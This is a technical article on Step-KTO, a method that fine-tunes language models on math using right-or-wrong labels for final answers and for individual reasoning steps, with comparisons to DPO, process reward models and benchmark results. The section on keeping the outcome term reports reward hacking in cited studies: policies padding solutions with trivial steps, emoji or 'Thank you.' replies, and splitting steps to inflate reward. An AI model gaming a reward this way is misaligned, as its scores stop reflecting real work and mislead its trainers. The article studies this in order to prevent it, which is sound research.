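# Step-KTO: Kahneman-Tversky optimization with right-or-wrong labels for each reasoning step

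## Learning from right-or-wrong labels: KTO and process reward models

Step-KTO is a method for fine-tuning language models on mathematics, using a right-or-wrong label for the final answer and another for each step of the written solution. Lin, Jin and colleagues, a group from Meta and National Taiwan University, described it in *Step-KTO* in January 2025 and presented it that November at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It addresses the problem that a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Training that checks only final answers then makes the wrong steps more likely along with the right ones.

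Step-KTO combines two older lines of work. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a model on single answers, each labeled good or bad, and process reward models score a solution step by step.

### Policy, reference model and DPO

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the product of these probabilities along an answer is the probability of the whole answer. The model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually from before training. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the implied reward compares the two:

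$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if the probability has not changed. An answer that has become twice as probable has an implied reward of log 2, or about 0.69.

The reason for calling this quantity a reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). Before DPO, researchers usually fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score under that model, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that for the policy that best solves this penalised problem, the reward of an answer equals $\beta$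 times its implied reward plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy alone, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

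$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

DPO needs pairs because of that cancellation. With one answer on its own, the unknown term stays in.

In mathematics, a checker labels each answer individually as right or wrong. To use DPO on such labels, one has to pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem. If the model always or never solves a problem, its own attempts can't provide such a pair.

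### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single labelled answers. They took its shape from prospect theory, the account that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In that theory a person values an outcome $z$ by its distance $d = z - z_0$ from a reference point $z_0$:

$$v = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\, |d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (d < 0) \end{cases}$$

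Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two constants from experiments with monetary gambles and found median values of 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 flattens the curve as gains or losses grow, so an extra ten dollars matters less to someone who is already a hundred dollars up. A $\lambda$ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

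In KTO the implied reward takes the place of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues also swapped the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, for the logistic function, which likewise flattens on both sides. The value of an answer is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

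and the loss is the average shortfall from the maximum value, where $\lambda_y$ stands for whichever of the two weights applies:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

Minimising the KTO loss makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable. On mathematics problems, "desirable" can simply mean that the final answer is correct.

The reference point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, $z_0 = \text{KL}(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x))$, which equals the average implied reward of answers drawn from the policy. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if its implied reward exceeds this average. If the policy makes good answers more likely through a change that also raises the implied rewards of its other outputs, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves.

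Drawing fresh answers from the policy to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the examples already in memory. They take a small batch of $m$ prompts and answers and shift the answers by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with answer 2, prompt 2 with answer 3, and the last prompt with answer 1. The estimate is the mean implied reward of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the mean is negative:

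$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

The mismatch is deliberate, because matched answers are often in the data for being notably good or bad, and their implied rewards are unusually large. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it requires only one more forward pass through the model. All examples in the batch share the estimate, and no gradient flows through it.

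The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens. With $\beta$ at its default of 0.1 and both weights at 1, a correct answer has a value of 0.5 when its implied reward equals the reference point, about 0.73 when it is 10 units above, and 0.99 when it is 50 units above. At 50 units above or below, the slope is about one thirty-eighth of the slope at the reference point, so the example has little effect on the policy. KTO therefore nearly ignores an answer labeled correct if the policy has come to assign it a very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the label may be wrong, but also as a risk, because the answer may be a hard example that the model should learn. Both possibilities matter for Step-KTO, whose step labels come from a language model and can be wrong.

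The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ mostly serve to balance the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight on desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable, that means $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. KTO can model loss aversion only if the weights differ. By default both are 1, which makes the loss neutral between gains and losses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, still uses these default weights for KTO. Even unequal weights match the theory only loosely, because they depend on the example's label and not on which side of the reference point $z_0$ its implied reward falls, so a correct answer keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its implied reward is below $z_0$.

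So standard KTO keeps two parts of prospect theory, the reference point and the curve that flattens for both gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested versions of KTO with one change each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Accuracy was 53.5% for standard KTO, 49.5% without the reference point, and 42.5% with a curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO. Adding loss aversion by setting $\lambda_D$ to half of $\lambda_U$ gave 47.0%. In this setup, at least, changing the curve lowered accuracy most, and loss aversion did not help.

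### How KTO compared with DPO

The same experiments gave KTO its early reputation in mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs. DPO raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.0% to 40.0%, while KTO raised it to 53.5% using the same pairs split into single good and bad answers. KTO still raised it to 50.0% with half the data, using only one answer from each pair.

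The gap was smaller in other tests. When GPT-4 judged responses to open-ended prompts, KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia models. Human raters preferred the KTO model's response to the dataset's own response in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that is binary to begin with, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number, and expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise or contradiction.

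These results come from preference data for general chat, so they do not settle how KTO behaves when the label is the correctness of a mathematical answer. They also compare two offline methods, DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of answers. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classes both methods as offline. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) starts from the observation that online methods, which draw new answers from the policy as it trains, generally perform better. It reports that modified versions of offline losses, including KTO, can close the gap.

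### Outcome supervision and process supervision

KTO can use labels from any source. An outcome label records whether the final answer is correct, and a program can usually produce it by comparing the answer with a known solution. A step label records whether one intermediate step is acceptable, which requires a judge who can follow the argument. Whether step labels are worth the extra effort was an open question well before Step-KTO.

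Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For outcome supervision, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned the model on those with the correct final answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it on complete solutions written by people. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process-trained model 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, however, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% from the process-trained one. These figures are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters must spot the error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0%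 if one is enough.

One of their examples shows such an error. A man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model computed six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The answer, 12, is correct, so an outcome label would mark the whole text as good.

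Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model, which score solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict, after every step, whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. People labelled the PRM's training data by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. When the PRM picked among 96 solutions from the process-trained policy, the share of correct-answer solutions containing wrong steps fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. The outcome-supervised model did almost as well, at 4.4%, and its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. The result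 suggests that outcome labels already carry part of the information in step labels, which would limit how much step labels can add.

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, returned to the question with a stronger model, far more human labels and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced some 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers showed people mainly solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The finished PRM scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, against 72.4% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. (Those 500 problems are MATH-500,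 later the main benchmark for Step-KTO.)

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues added a controlled test in which the large PRM labelled the same data for smaller reward models. Process supervision again did clearly better, at every amount of data. They used the reward models only to pick solutions and did not change the model that wrote them.

Neither study shows that a correct step reveals how the model got its answer. Uesato and colleagues noted that written reasoning need not represent the computation inside the network. Step labels indicate whether the text is correct, which is separate from whether it faithfully reflects that computation.

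### What a process reward model is for

Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies process rewards to question answering with retrieved documents, describes two. One estimates the quality of a step automatically by sampling continuations from it and checking the answers they reach. The other has the PRM write out its reasons before it judges the step. Researchers can also prompt a general language model to judge the steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) calls such a judge a critic model, reserves the name PRM for models that assign scores, and cites evidence that critics do better than PRMs on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Lin and colleagues, however, use "process reward model" for a prompted judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which labels each step 1 or 0.

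Any PRM can be used in three ways. The first is to rank finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, which leaves the policy unchanged. The second is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues tried a version of this in which the PRM chose the best of 96 candidates for each next step and the policy then trained on the resulting solutions. Final-answer error was 12.9%, about the same as the 12.7% they got with an outcome-supervised reward model in the same role. The risk is that the policy exploits the PRM's mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning with step-level supervision, treats direct reliance on PRM scores as problematic for that reason.

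Step-KTO uses its PRM for the remaining job, labelling training data. The PRM labels the steps of sampled solutions before the policy updates, and the labels go into the dataset. *PRO-Step* also builds training data with a PRM, but turns the scores into preference pairs. A pair for a single step requires generating two continuations from the same point in a solution, one better than the other. KTO can use each step's label without a pair, and Lin and colleagues apply its value function to steps as well as to whole answers. Labelling in advance keeps the policy from optimizing for the PRM's score during an update, though the policy will still learn from any step the PRM mislabels.

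## The Step-KTO loss and training loop

Step-KTO applies KTO's value function to the whole solution and to each labelled step, then adds the two losses. This requires solutions with recognisable steps, so Lin and colleagues prompt the policy to put a numbered heading above each step when a problem needs three or more. For simpler problems, they prompt it to give a concise solution, which leaves fewer steps to label.

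### The loss

Let a solution $y$ consist of the steps $s_1, \dots, s_S$. The implied reward of step $s_h$ compares how probable the two models find it, given the problem and the steps before it:

$$r_\theta(x,s_h) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})}$$

The reference point for steps is the divergence between policy and reference model over a single step:

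$$z_0^{\text{step}} = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(s'_h \mid x, s'_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(s'_h \mid x, s'_{<h})\big)$$

It serves the same purpose as in KTO, and the value function has the same form, with the step label in place of the outcome label:

$$v^{\text{step}}(x,s_h) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D^{\text{step}}\, \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{step}} (r_\theta(x,s_h) - z_0^{\text{step}})\big) & \text{if the step label is 1} \\ \lambda_U^{\text{step}}\, \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{step}} (z_0^{\text{step}} - r_\theta(x,s_h))\big) & \text{if the step label is 0} \end{cases}$$

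The step loss is the average shortfall from the maximum value, and the full loss is a plain sum:

$$L_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^{\text{step}} - v^{\text{step}}(x,s_h)\right], \qquad L_{\text{Step-KTO}} = L_{\text{KTO}} + L_{\text{step}}$$

A solution with $S$ steps has $S-1$ step labels. The last step contains the final answer, and only the outcome label applies to it.

The two terms act on the same quantities. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the logarithms add up. This holds for both models, and therefore for the difference between them:

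$$r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{h=1}^{S} r_\theta(x,s_h)$$

Outcome-only KTO already trains every step, but its loss depends only on the sum of the steps' log-probability ratios. It therefore pushes all the steps of a solution in the same direction, with equal weight. Good steps are favored over bad ones only across many samples, when they appear more often in successful solutions. Step labels allow training to separate good steps from bad ones within a single solution.

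### An earlier version for factual accuracy

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) had already added a sentence-level KTO loss to the ordinary KTO loss to make long answers more factual. Yun-Nung Chen is an author of both FactAlign and Step-KTO, and Lin and colleagues cite FactAlign where they define the value of a step. In FactAlign, GPT-3.5 breaks each sentence into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. A sentence counts as desirable only if the passages support all its claims. The sentence-level loss, fKTO, averages over the sentences of an answer and has a weight of 2.0 in the total loss.

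Huang and Chen measured the effect of fKTO with f1@100, a score that combines the share of supported claims with the number of claims, up to 100. After one round of training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 77.10 with fKTO and 73.12 without it. Three rounds, each with fresh samples, raised the score to 86.51, so repetition contributed more than the sentence labels. fKTO sometimes made training unstable, and Huang and Chen suspected that sentence labels were too sparse, because most of their training data was general chat without them.

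They used a larger $\beta$ for sentences (0.5) than for whole answers (0.1). One sentence has a smaller implied reward than a whole answer, so with the same $\beta$ its loss would have less effect. Changing the sentence $\beta$ made a modest difference, with an f1@100 of 75.86 at 0.1 and 75.12 at 1.0. Lin and colleagues report a $\beta$ of 0.1 for all methods and mention no separate value for steps.

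### A worked example

The numbers in this example follow from the formulas and do not appear in *Step-KTO*. At the start of the first round the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implied rewards and both reference points are zero. Suppose that $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{step}}$ are 0.1 and that all the weights $\lambda$ are 1. As Ethayarajh and colleagues do in KTO, hold the reference point fixed during the update. The slope of the value function is then

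$$\beta\, \sigma(0)\,\big(1-\sigma(0)\big) = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

Each term therefore pushes the log-probability of its text up or down, depending on the label, with a strength of 0.025. Because the implied rewards of the steps add up to that of the whole solution, the outcome term applies its full 0.025 to every step.

The step term's contribution depends on how heavily a step is weighted relative to a solution. The table gives the total push on one intermediate step, first if the solution's step terms are summed, then if they are averaged over five labelled steps.

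| Final answer | Step label | Outcome-only KTO | Step terms summed | Step terms averaged over 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Good | −0.025 | 0 | −0.020 |
| Wrong | Bad | −0.025 | −0.050 | −0.030 |
| Right | Good | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.030 |
| Right | Bad | +0.025 | 0 | +0.020 |

With summed terms, Step-KTO no longer penalises the good steps of a failed solution and concentrates the penalty on the faulty one. It also no longer reinforces a faulty step in a solution with a correct answer. With averaged terms, the step label adds or subtracts only $0.025/n$ for a solution with $n$ labelled steps, so the outcome label still determines whether a step becomes more or less probable. A faulty step in a solution with a correct answer therefore still becomes more probable, only slightly more slowly than the steps around it.

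Lin and colleagues do not specify which of these they did. They write the step loss as an average over steps, which, read literally, is close to the last column, but an implementation could differ. They also do not give the values of $\lambda$, though they say their value function embodies loss aversion, which would require unequal weights. With Huang and Chen's settings, each sentence gets an initial push of $0.25/n$ if the inner weights are 1. In a ten-sentence answer, that equals the 0.025 from the whole-answer term, so their sentence labels could cancel it.

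Failed solutions often begin with correct steps, and these can be useful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions from reinforcement learning and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. When a model continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt, it reached the right answer at least once on 8 of 30 competition problems that it had failed in all 32 previous attempts.

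Liu and colleagues also describe the case where a successful and a failed solution share their first steps. Using the table's values, the shared steps get +0.025 from the successful solution and −0.025 from the failed one under outcome labels alone, so the two cancel. With summed step terms, they get +0.050 from the successful solution and 0 from the failed one.

The zeros in the table are exact only at the start, and even then a step's probability can change because all texts share the same network weights. The balance between the terms also shifts, so step labels can keep moving the policy after the outcome label has nearly stopped moving it. Suppose each of ten steps in a correct solution has gained 5 units of implied reward while the reference points have stayed near zero. The whole solution has gained 50, where the curve is almost flat, and the outcome push has fallen to about 0.0007.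 The push from a single step's own term is still about 0.0235, or 0.0026 if averaged over the nine labelled steps.

Because the slope is nearly constant, the value function gives little protection against wrong step labels when $\beta$ is 0.1. KTO tolerates mislabelled answers only far from the reference point, and a single step would have to move by tens of units to get there.

### Where the labels come from

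The policy writes its final answer in a box, and a rule sets the outcome label by matching that text against the known answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Outcome-only KTO would then lower the probability of every step in a sound solution. Accurate step labels would partly or wholly offset this.

To label the steps, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct receives the problem, the correct solution and all the steps of the policy's attempt at once. For each step, in order, it must write a brief reflection and then a decision, "positive" or "negative". The reflections must total under 200 words. It decides based on whether the step contributes positively to reaching the correct solution, and should reserve "negative" for steps that are "clearly incorrect and prevent the solution from progressing".

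Elsewhere Lin and colleagues describe the step label as a measure of whether a step is locally valid. The labelling instruction is more lenient. A false statement that does no damage can pass, and so can a true one that leads nowhere. In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many real values of $x$ make $\sqrt{120-\sqrt{x}}$ an integer. A model trained with Step-KTO listed 121 among the perfect squares up to 120, noted in the same step that 121 is too large, and went on to reach the correct answer, 11. A second language model, which Lin and colleagues used to look for errors, marked that step as wrong. Under the labelling instruction it would be positive, because the mistake did not hinder the solution.

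This matters most for the errors that motivated the method. If a solution reaches the right answer, none of its steps prevented it from doing so. A judge that followed its instruction literally would therefore almost never mark a step in such a solution negative, and the last row of the table would rarely apply. A step like "2 days in a day" from the face-mask problem would get a negative label only if the judge were stricter than its instruction.

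The judge also depends on the reference solution. It is much larger than the policy when the policy is an 8-billion-parameter model, but Lin and colleagues also train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same model as the judge, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With these two models, the judge's main advantage is access to the correct solution. Lin and colleagues list this dependence among the method's limitations, because the label is hard to define without good reference solutions or where people disagree on what a correct intermediate step is.

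### One round of training

Training starts from a model $M_0$. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this is the released model. Lin and colleagues first fine-tune the Llama-3.1 models on solutions from the training data. The problems come from NuminaMath, a large collection that ranges from elementary school to high-school competitions and includes solutions. Lin and colleagues removed its synthetic questions and one further subset because no human had verified the answers. A round then goes as follows:

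1. The current model writes eight solutions to each problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 so that they differ.
2. The text match gives each solution its outcome label. If all eight are correct, the problem drops out for this round. If none is, the reference solution joins the data as a correct example.
3. The judge labels the intermediate steps of the selected solutions.
4. The policy trains on the labelled solutions with the Step-KTO loss, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

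The first round uses samples from $M_0$, which all the compared methods share. From the second round on, each method learns from samples generated by its own previous model. Step-KTO is thus an offline method that refreshes its data between rounds. Lin and colleagues trained for about 2,000 updates of roughly a million tokens each on 64 H100 processors.

They also limited the data to two randomly chosen pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution per problem, so that Step-KTO and methods that need pairs, such as DPO, train on the same number of examples. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves much of KTO's flexibility unused. If seven of the eight samples are correct, at least five of the correct ones are left out. Only the step labels remain unpaired, since a solution can have any mix of good and bad steps.

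Dropping the problems with eight correct answers has a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues drop them to concentrate on problems where the model can still improve, which makes sense if only final answers count. But some of the dropped solutions may contain faulty steps that a method with step labels could learn from.

When the policy cannot yet solve a problem, adding the reference solution gives it a correct example. However, the policy did not generate that example and may assign it a low probability. Lin and colleagues leave open whether Step-KTO could begin to improve a model whose answers are always wrong and whose steps are rarely right.

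### Why the outcome term stays

Lin and colleagues do not train on step labels alone, because good steps do not always add up to a solution. They also warn that a policy can exploit step rewards by repeating trivial steps, citing a reinforcement learning study by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH with a reward for a correct final answer plus a PRM's score for every step. The model learned to write long runs of short steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji. Many of these steps still earned positive scores, so adding them increased the total reward. Accuracy was lower than with the final-answer reward alone.

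That experiment used an outcome reward throughout, so including one is not enough by itself. The problem arose because the sum of step rewards had no upper limit. Gao and colleagues removed the incentive in two ways. The first method shifts and caps the scores so that no step can earn more than zero. The second rewards only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which keeps the total bounded for any number of steps.

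Newer models still have this problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with a PRM. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed after about 25 updates, even when they included some final-answer rewards. Training was far more stable when they valued each solution by its worst step, but a model that learned from the PRM alone still began to exploit it at around update 270. In such cases the policy wrote empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", which the PRM scored highly. Cheng and colleagues call this inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward. Supplying true answers for about a tenth of the 8,000 problems kept training stable, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.3% to 53.3%. These results support the decision to keep an outcome term, provided that the step rewards cannot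 grow without limit.

In 2026 Liu and colleagues found a form of reward hacking they call step inflation. When they rewarded the part of a failed solution before its first error, the policy learned to split large steps into many small ones so that more of its text came before the error. They reduced the effect by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition and unnecessary reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking.

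Step-KTO is less exposed than these methods. Because the labels are fixed in advance, the policy cannot increase its reward by writing extra steps during training, and the value of each step has an upper limit. The same process could still happen more slowly between rounds. Nothing in the judge's instruction calls for a negative label on a trivial but correct step. In a solution with a correct answer, both terms of the loss raise the probability of such a step, which makes similar padding more likely in the next round's samples. If the step terms are summed, a padded solution also carries more weight in training than a concise one. Tracking the number of steps per solution from round to round would show whether this happens.

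## The authors' experiments on accuracy and reasoning errors

Lin and colleagues trained three of Meta's models with Step-KTO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. The 8B model went through three rounds of training and each 70B model through one.

### Tests and baselines

The authors then tested the models on three sets of problems. MATH-500 is the largest. AMC23 has 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME24 has 30 from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single greedy solution, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Maj@8 is the accuracy of the most common answer among eight sampled solutions.

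Outcome-only KTO is the most important baseline because it differs from Step-KTO only in lacking the step term. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the model's own correct solutions. IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimization) trains on pairs of a right and a wrong solution, using DPO's loss plus a term that raises the probability of the right one. Lin and colleagues ran IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO, for one round on the 8B model.

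Another baseline, *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), also learns from individual steps. It finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, samples new continuations from just before it and keeps those that reach the right answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first step of such a continuation to the wrong step. About 10,000 of these pairs raised accuracy on the full MATH test by 1.0 to 1.5 points for 7B models and by up to 3.0 points for a 72B model. Step-DPO uses the correct steps before the error only as context, whereas *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step.

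For each method, Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH test problems outside MATH-500. This treats the methods alike, but the AMC23 and AIME24 scores therefore come from checkpoints chosen for their results on MATH. They also removed training problems that matched a test question exactly, ignoring case and punctuation. The filter could miss reworded duplicates, but these would probably help all the methods about equally.

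### Accuracy

The table gives Pass@1 in percent, after three rounds for the 8B model and one round for the others.

| Model | Test | Start (M0) | Rejection fine-tuning | IRPO | Outcome-only KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| | AMC23 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| | AIME24 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH-500 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
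| | AMC23 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| | AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| | AMC23 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| | AIME24 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

In the headline result, Step-KTO raised the 8B starting model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.4% to 63.2%. Outcome-only KTO gained 7.2 of those 9.8 points without step labels, so the step labels account for the remaining 2.6.

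On MATH-500, the step labels added less to the larger models: 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of Llama-3.1-70B's improvement came before Step-KTO began. The released model scored 64.8%, and initial fine-tuning on solutions from the training data raised that to 74.6%. One round of Step-KTO then added 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for outcome-only KTO.

Step-KTO also outperformed KTO under majority voting. On MATH-500, the 8B model reached a Maj@8 of 64.6% with Step-KTO and 61.6% with KTO, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 81.6% with Step-KTO and 79.8% with KTO.

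Lin and colleagues conclude that step labels are especially useful on harder problems, but the AIME24 results offer little support for this. The 8B model solved five problems with either method, and Llama-3.1-70B solved one more with Step-KTO than with KTO. Llama-3.3-70B solved nine with Step-KTO and six with KTO, but it had solved eight before either was applied, so the gap is partly due to KTO lowering its score.

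These scores are now far behind the state of the art. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports 70.0% on AIME24 for Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the model that reached 16.7% with Step-KTO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three much larger models above 97% on the 2026 AIME. The comparison between the losses doesn't depend on the absolute scores, but the models tested had much more room to improve than current ones.

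### The course over three rounds

On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 59.4%, 63.6% and 63.2% after successive rounds of Step-KTO, and 56.2%, 59.4% and 60.6% with KTO. Step-KTO led by 3.2, 4.2 and 2.6 points, and its first-round score matched KTO's second-round score. Step-KTO's score did not improve in the third round.

Step-KTO improved less steadily on AMC23. Its score fell from 35.0% (14 problems solved) to 22.5% (9) in the first round, then rose to 40.0% (16) and 47.5% (19). Lin and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, which fits the later rounds but not the first. Step-KTO's final lead over KTO was five problems, the same number it lost in the first round.

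IRPO's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.2% after one round, when it was ahead of KTO, to 55.4% after three. Comparing all methods after the third round therefore understates IRPO's best performance. Step-KTO's final lead over IRPO is 7.8 points, but it shrinks to 5.0 against IRPO's first-round score.

Step-DPO was trained for only one round. It then scored 56.8% on MATH-500, against 59.4% for Step-KTO, but did better on AMC23, with 27.5% against 22.5%. Lin and colleagues say they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for "error identification and rejection sampling". If that model also wrote the corrected steps, Step-DPO may have been at a disadvantage. Lai and colleagues reached 55.8% on MATH when the policy generated its own corrections and 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote them. The experiment does not show how Step-DPO would have performed over three rounds.

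### How firm the gains are

The problem counts and standard errors below are calculated from the percentages Lin and colleagues published and do not appear in their paper. On MATH-500, the 8B model solved 316 problems with Step-KTO and 303 with KTO, a difference of 13 problems, or 2.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The Step-KTO model solved 49 more problems than the starting model, a gain of more than three standard errors. The results are therefore strong evidence that training helped, but not that the step labels added to the benefit.

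A paired comparison would be more sensitive because both models answered the same problems, but it requires knowing how many problems exactly one model solved. By the usual approximation, a lead of 13 problems is significant at the conventional 5% level only if there were fewer than about 44 such problems. Two models of this size that have gone through three separate rounds of training probably differ on more problems than that, though the published results are not enough to confirm it.

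The gap on AMC23 is larger, at 12.5 points, but that is five problems out of 40, and the standard error is about 11 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5B and 7B parameters 20 times each on the same three tests, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in Pass@1, with the most variation on AIME24 and AMC23, and recommend averaging at least ten runs.

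Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled each answer at random, whereas Lin and colleagues used greedy solutions for Pass@1, which removes that source of variation. But Hochlehnert and colleagues also saw AIME24 scores move by up to 8 points when the same model ran on different computing clusters. Greedy decoding also doesn't remove chance in training, such as which solutions the model happens to sample in a round. Measuring that effect would require repeated training runs, and Lin and colleagues report none.

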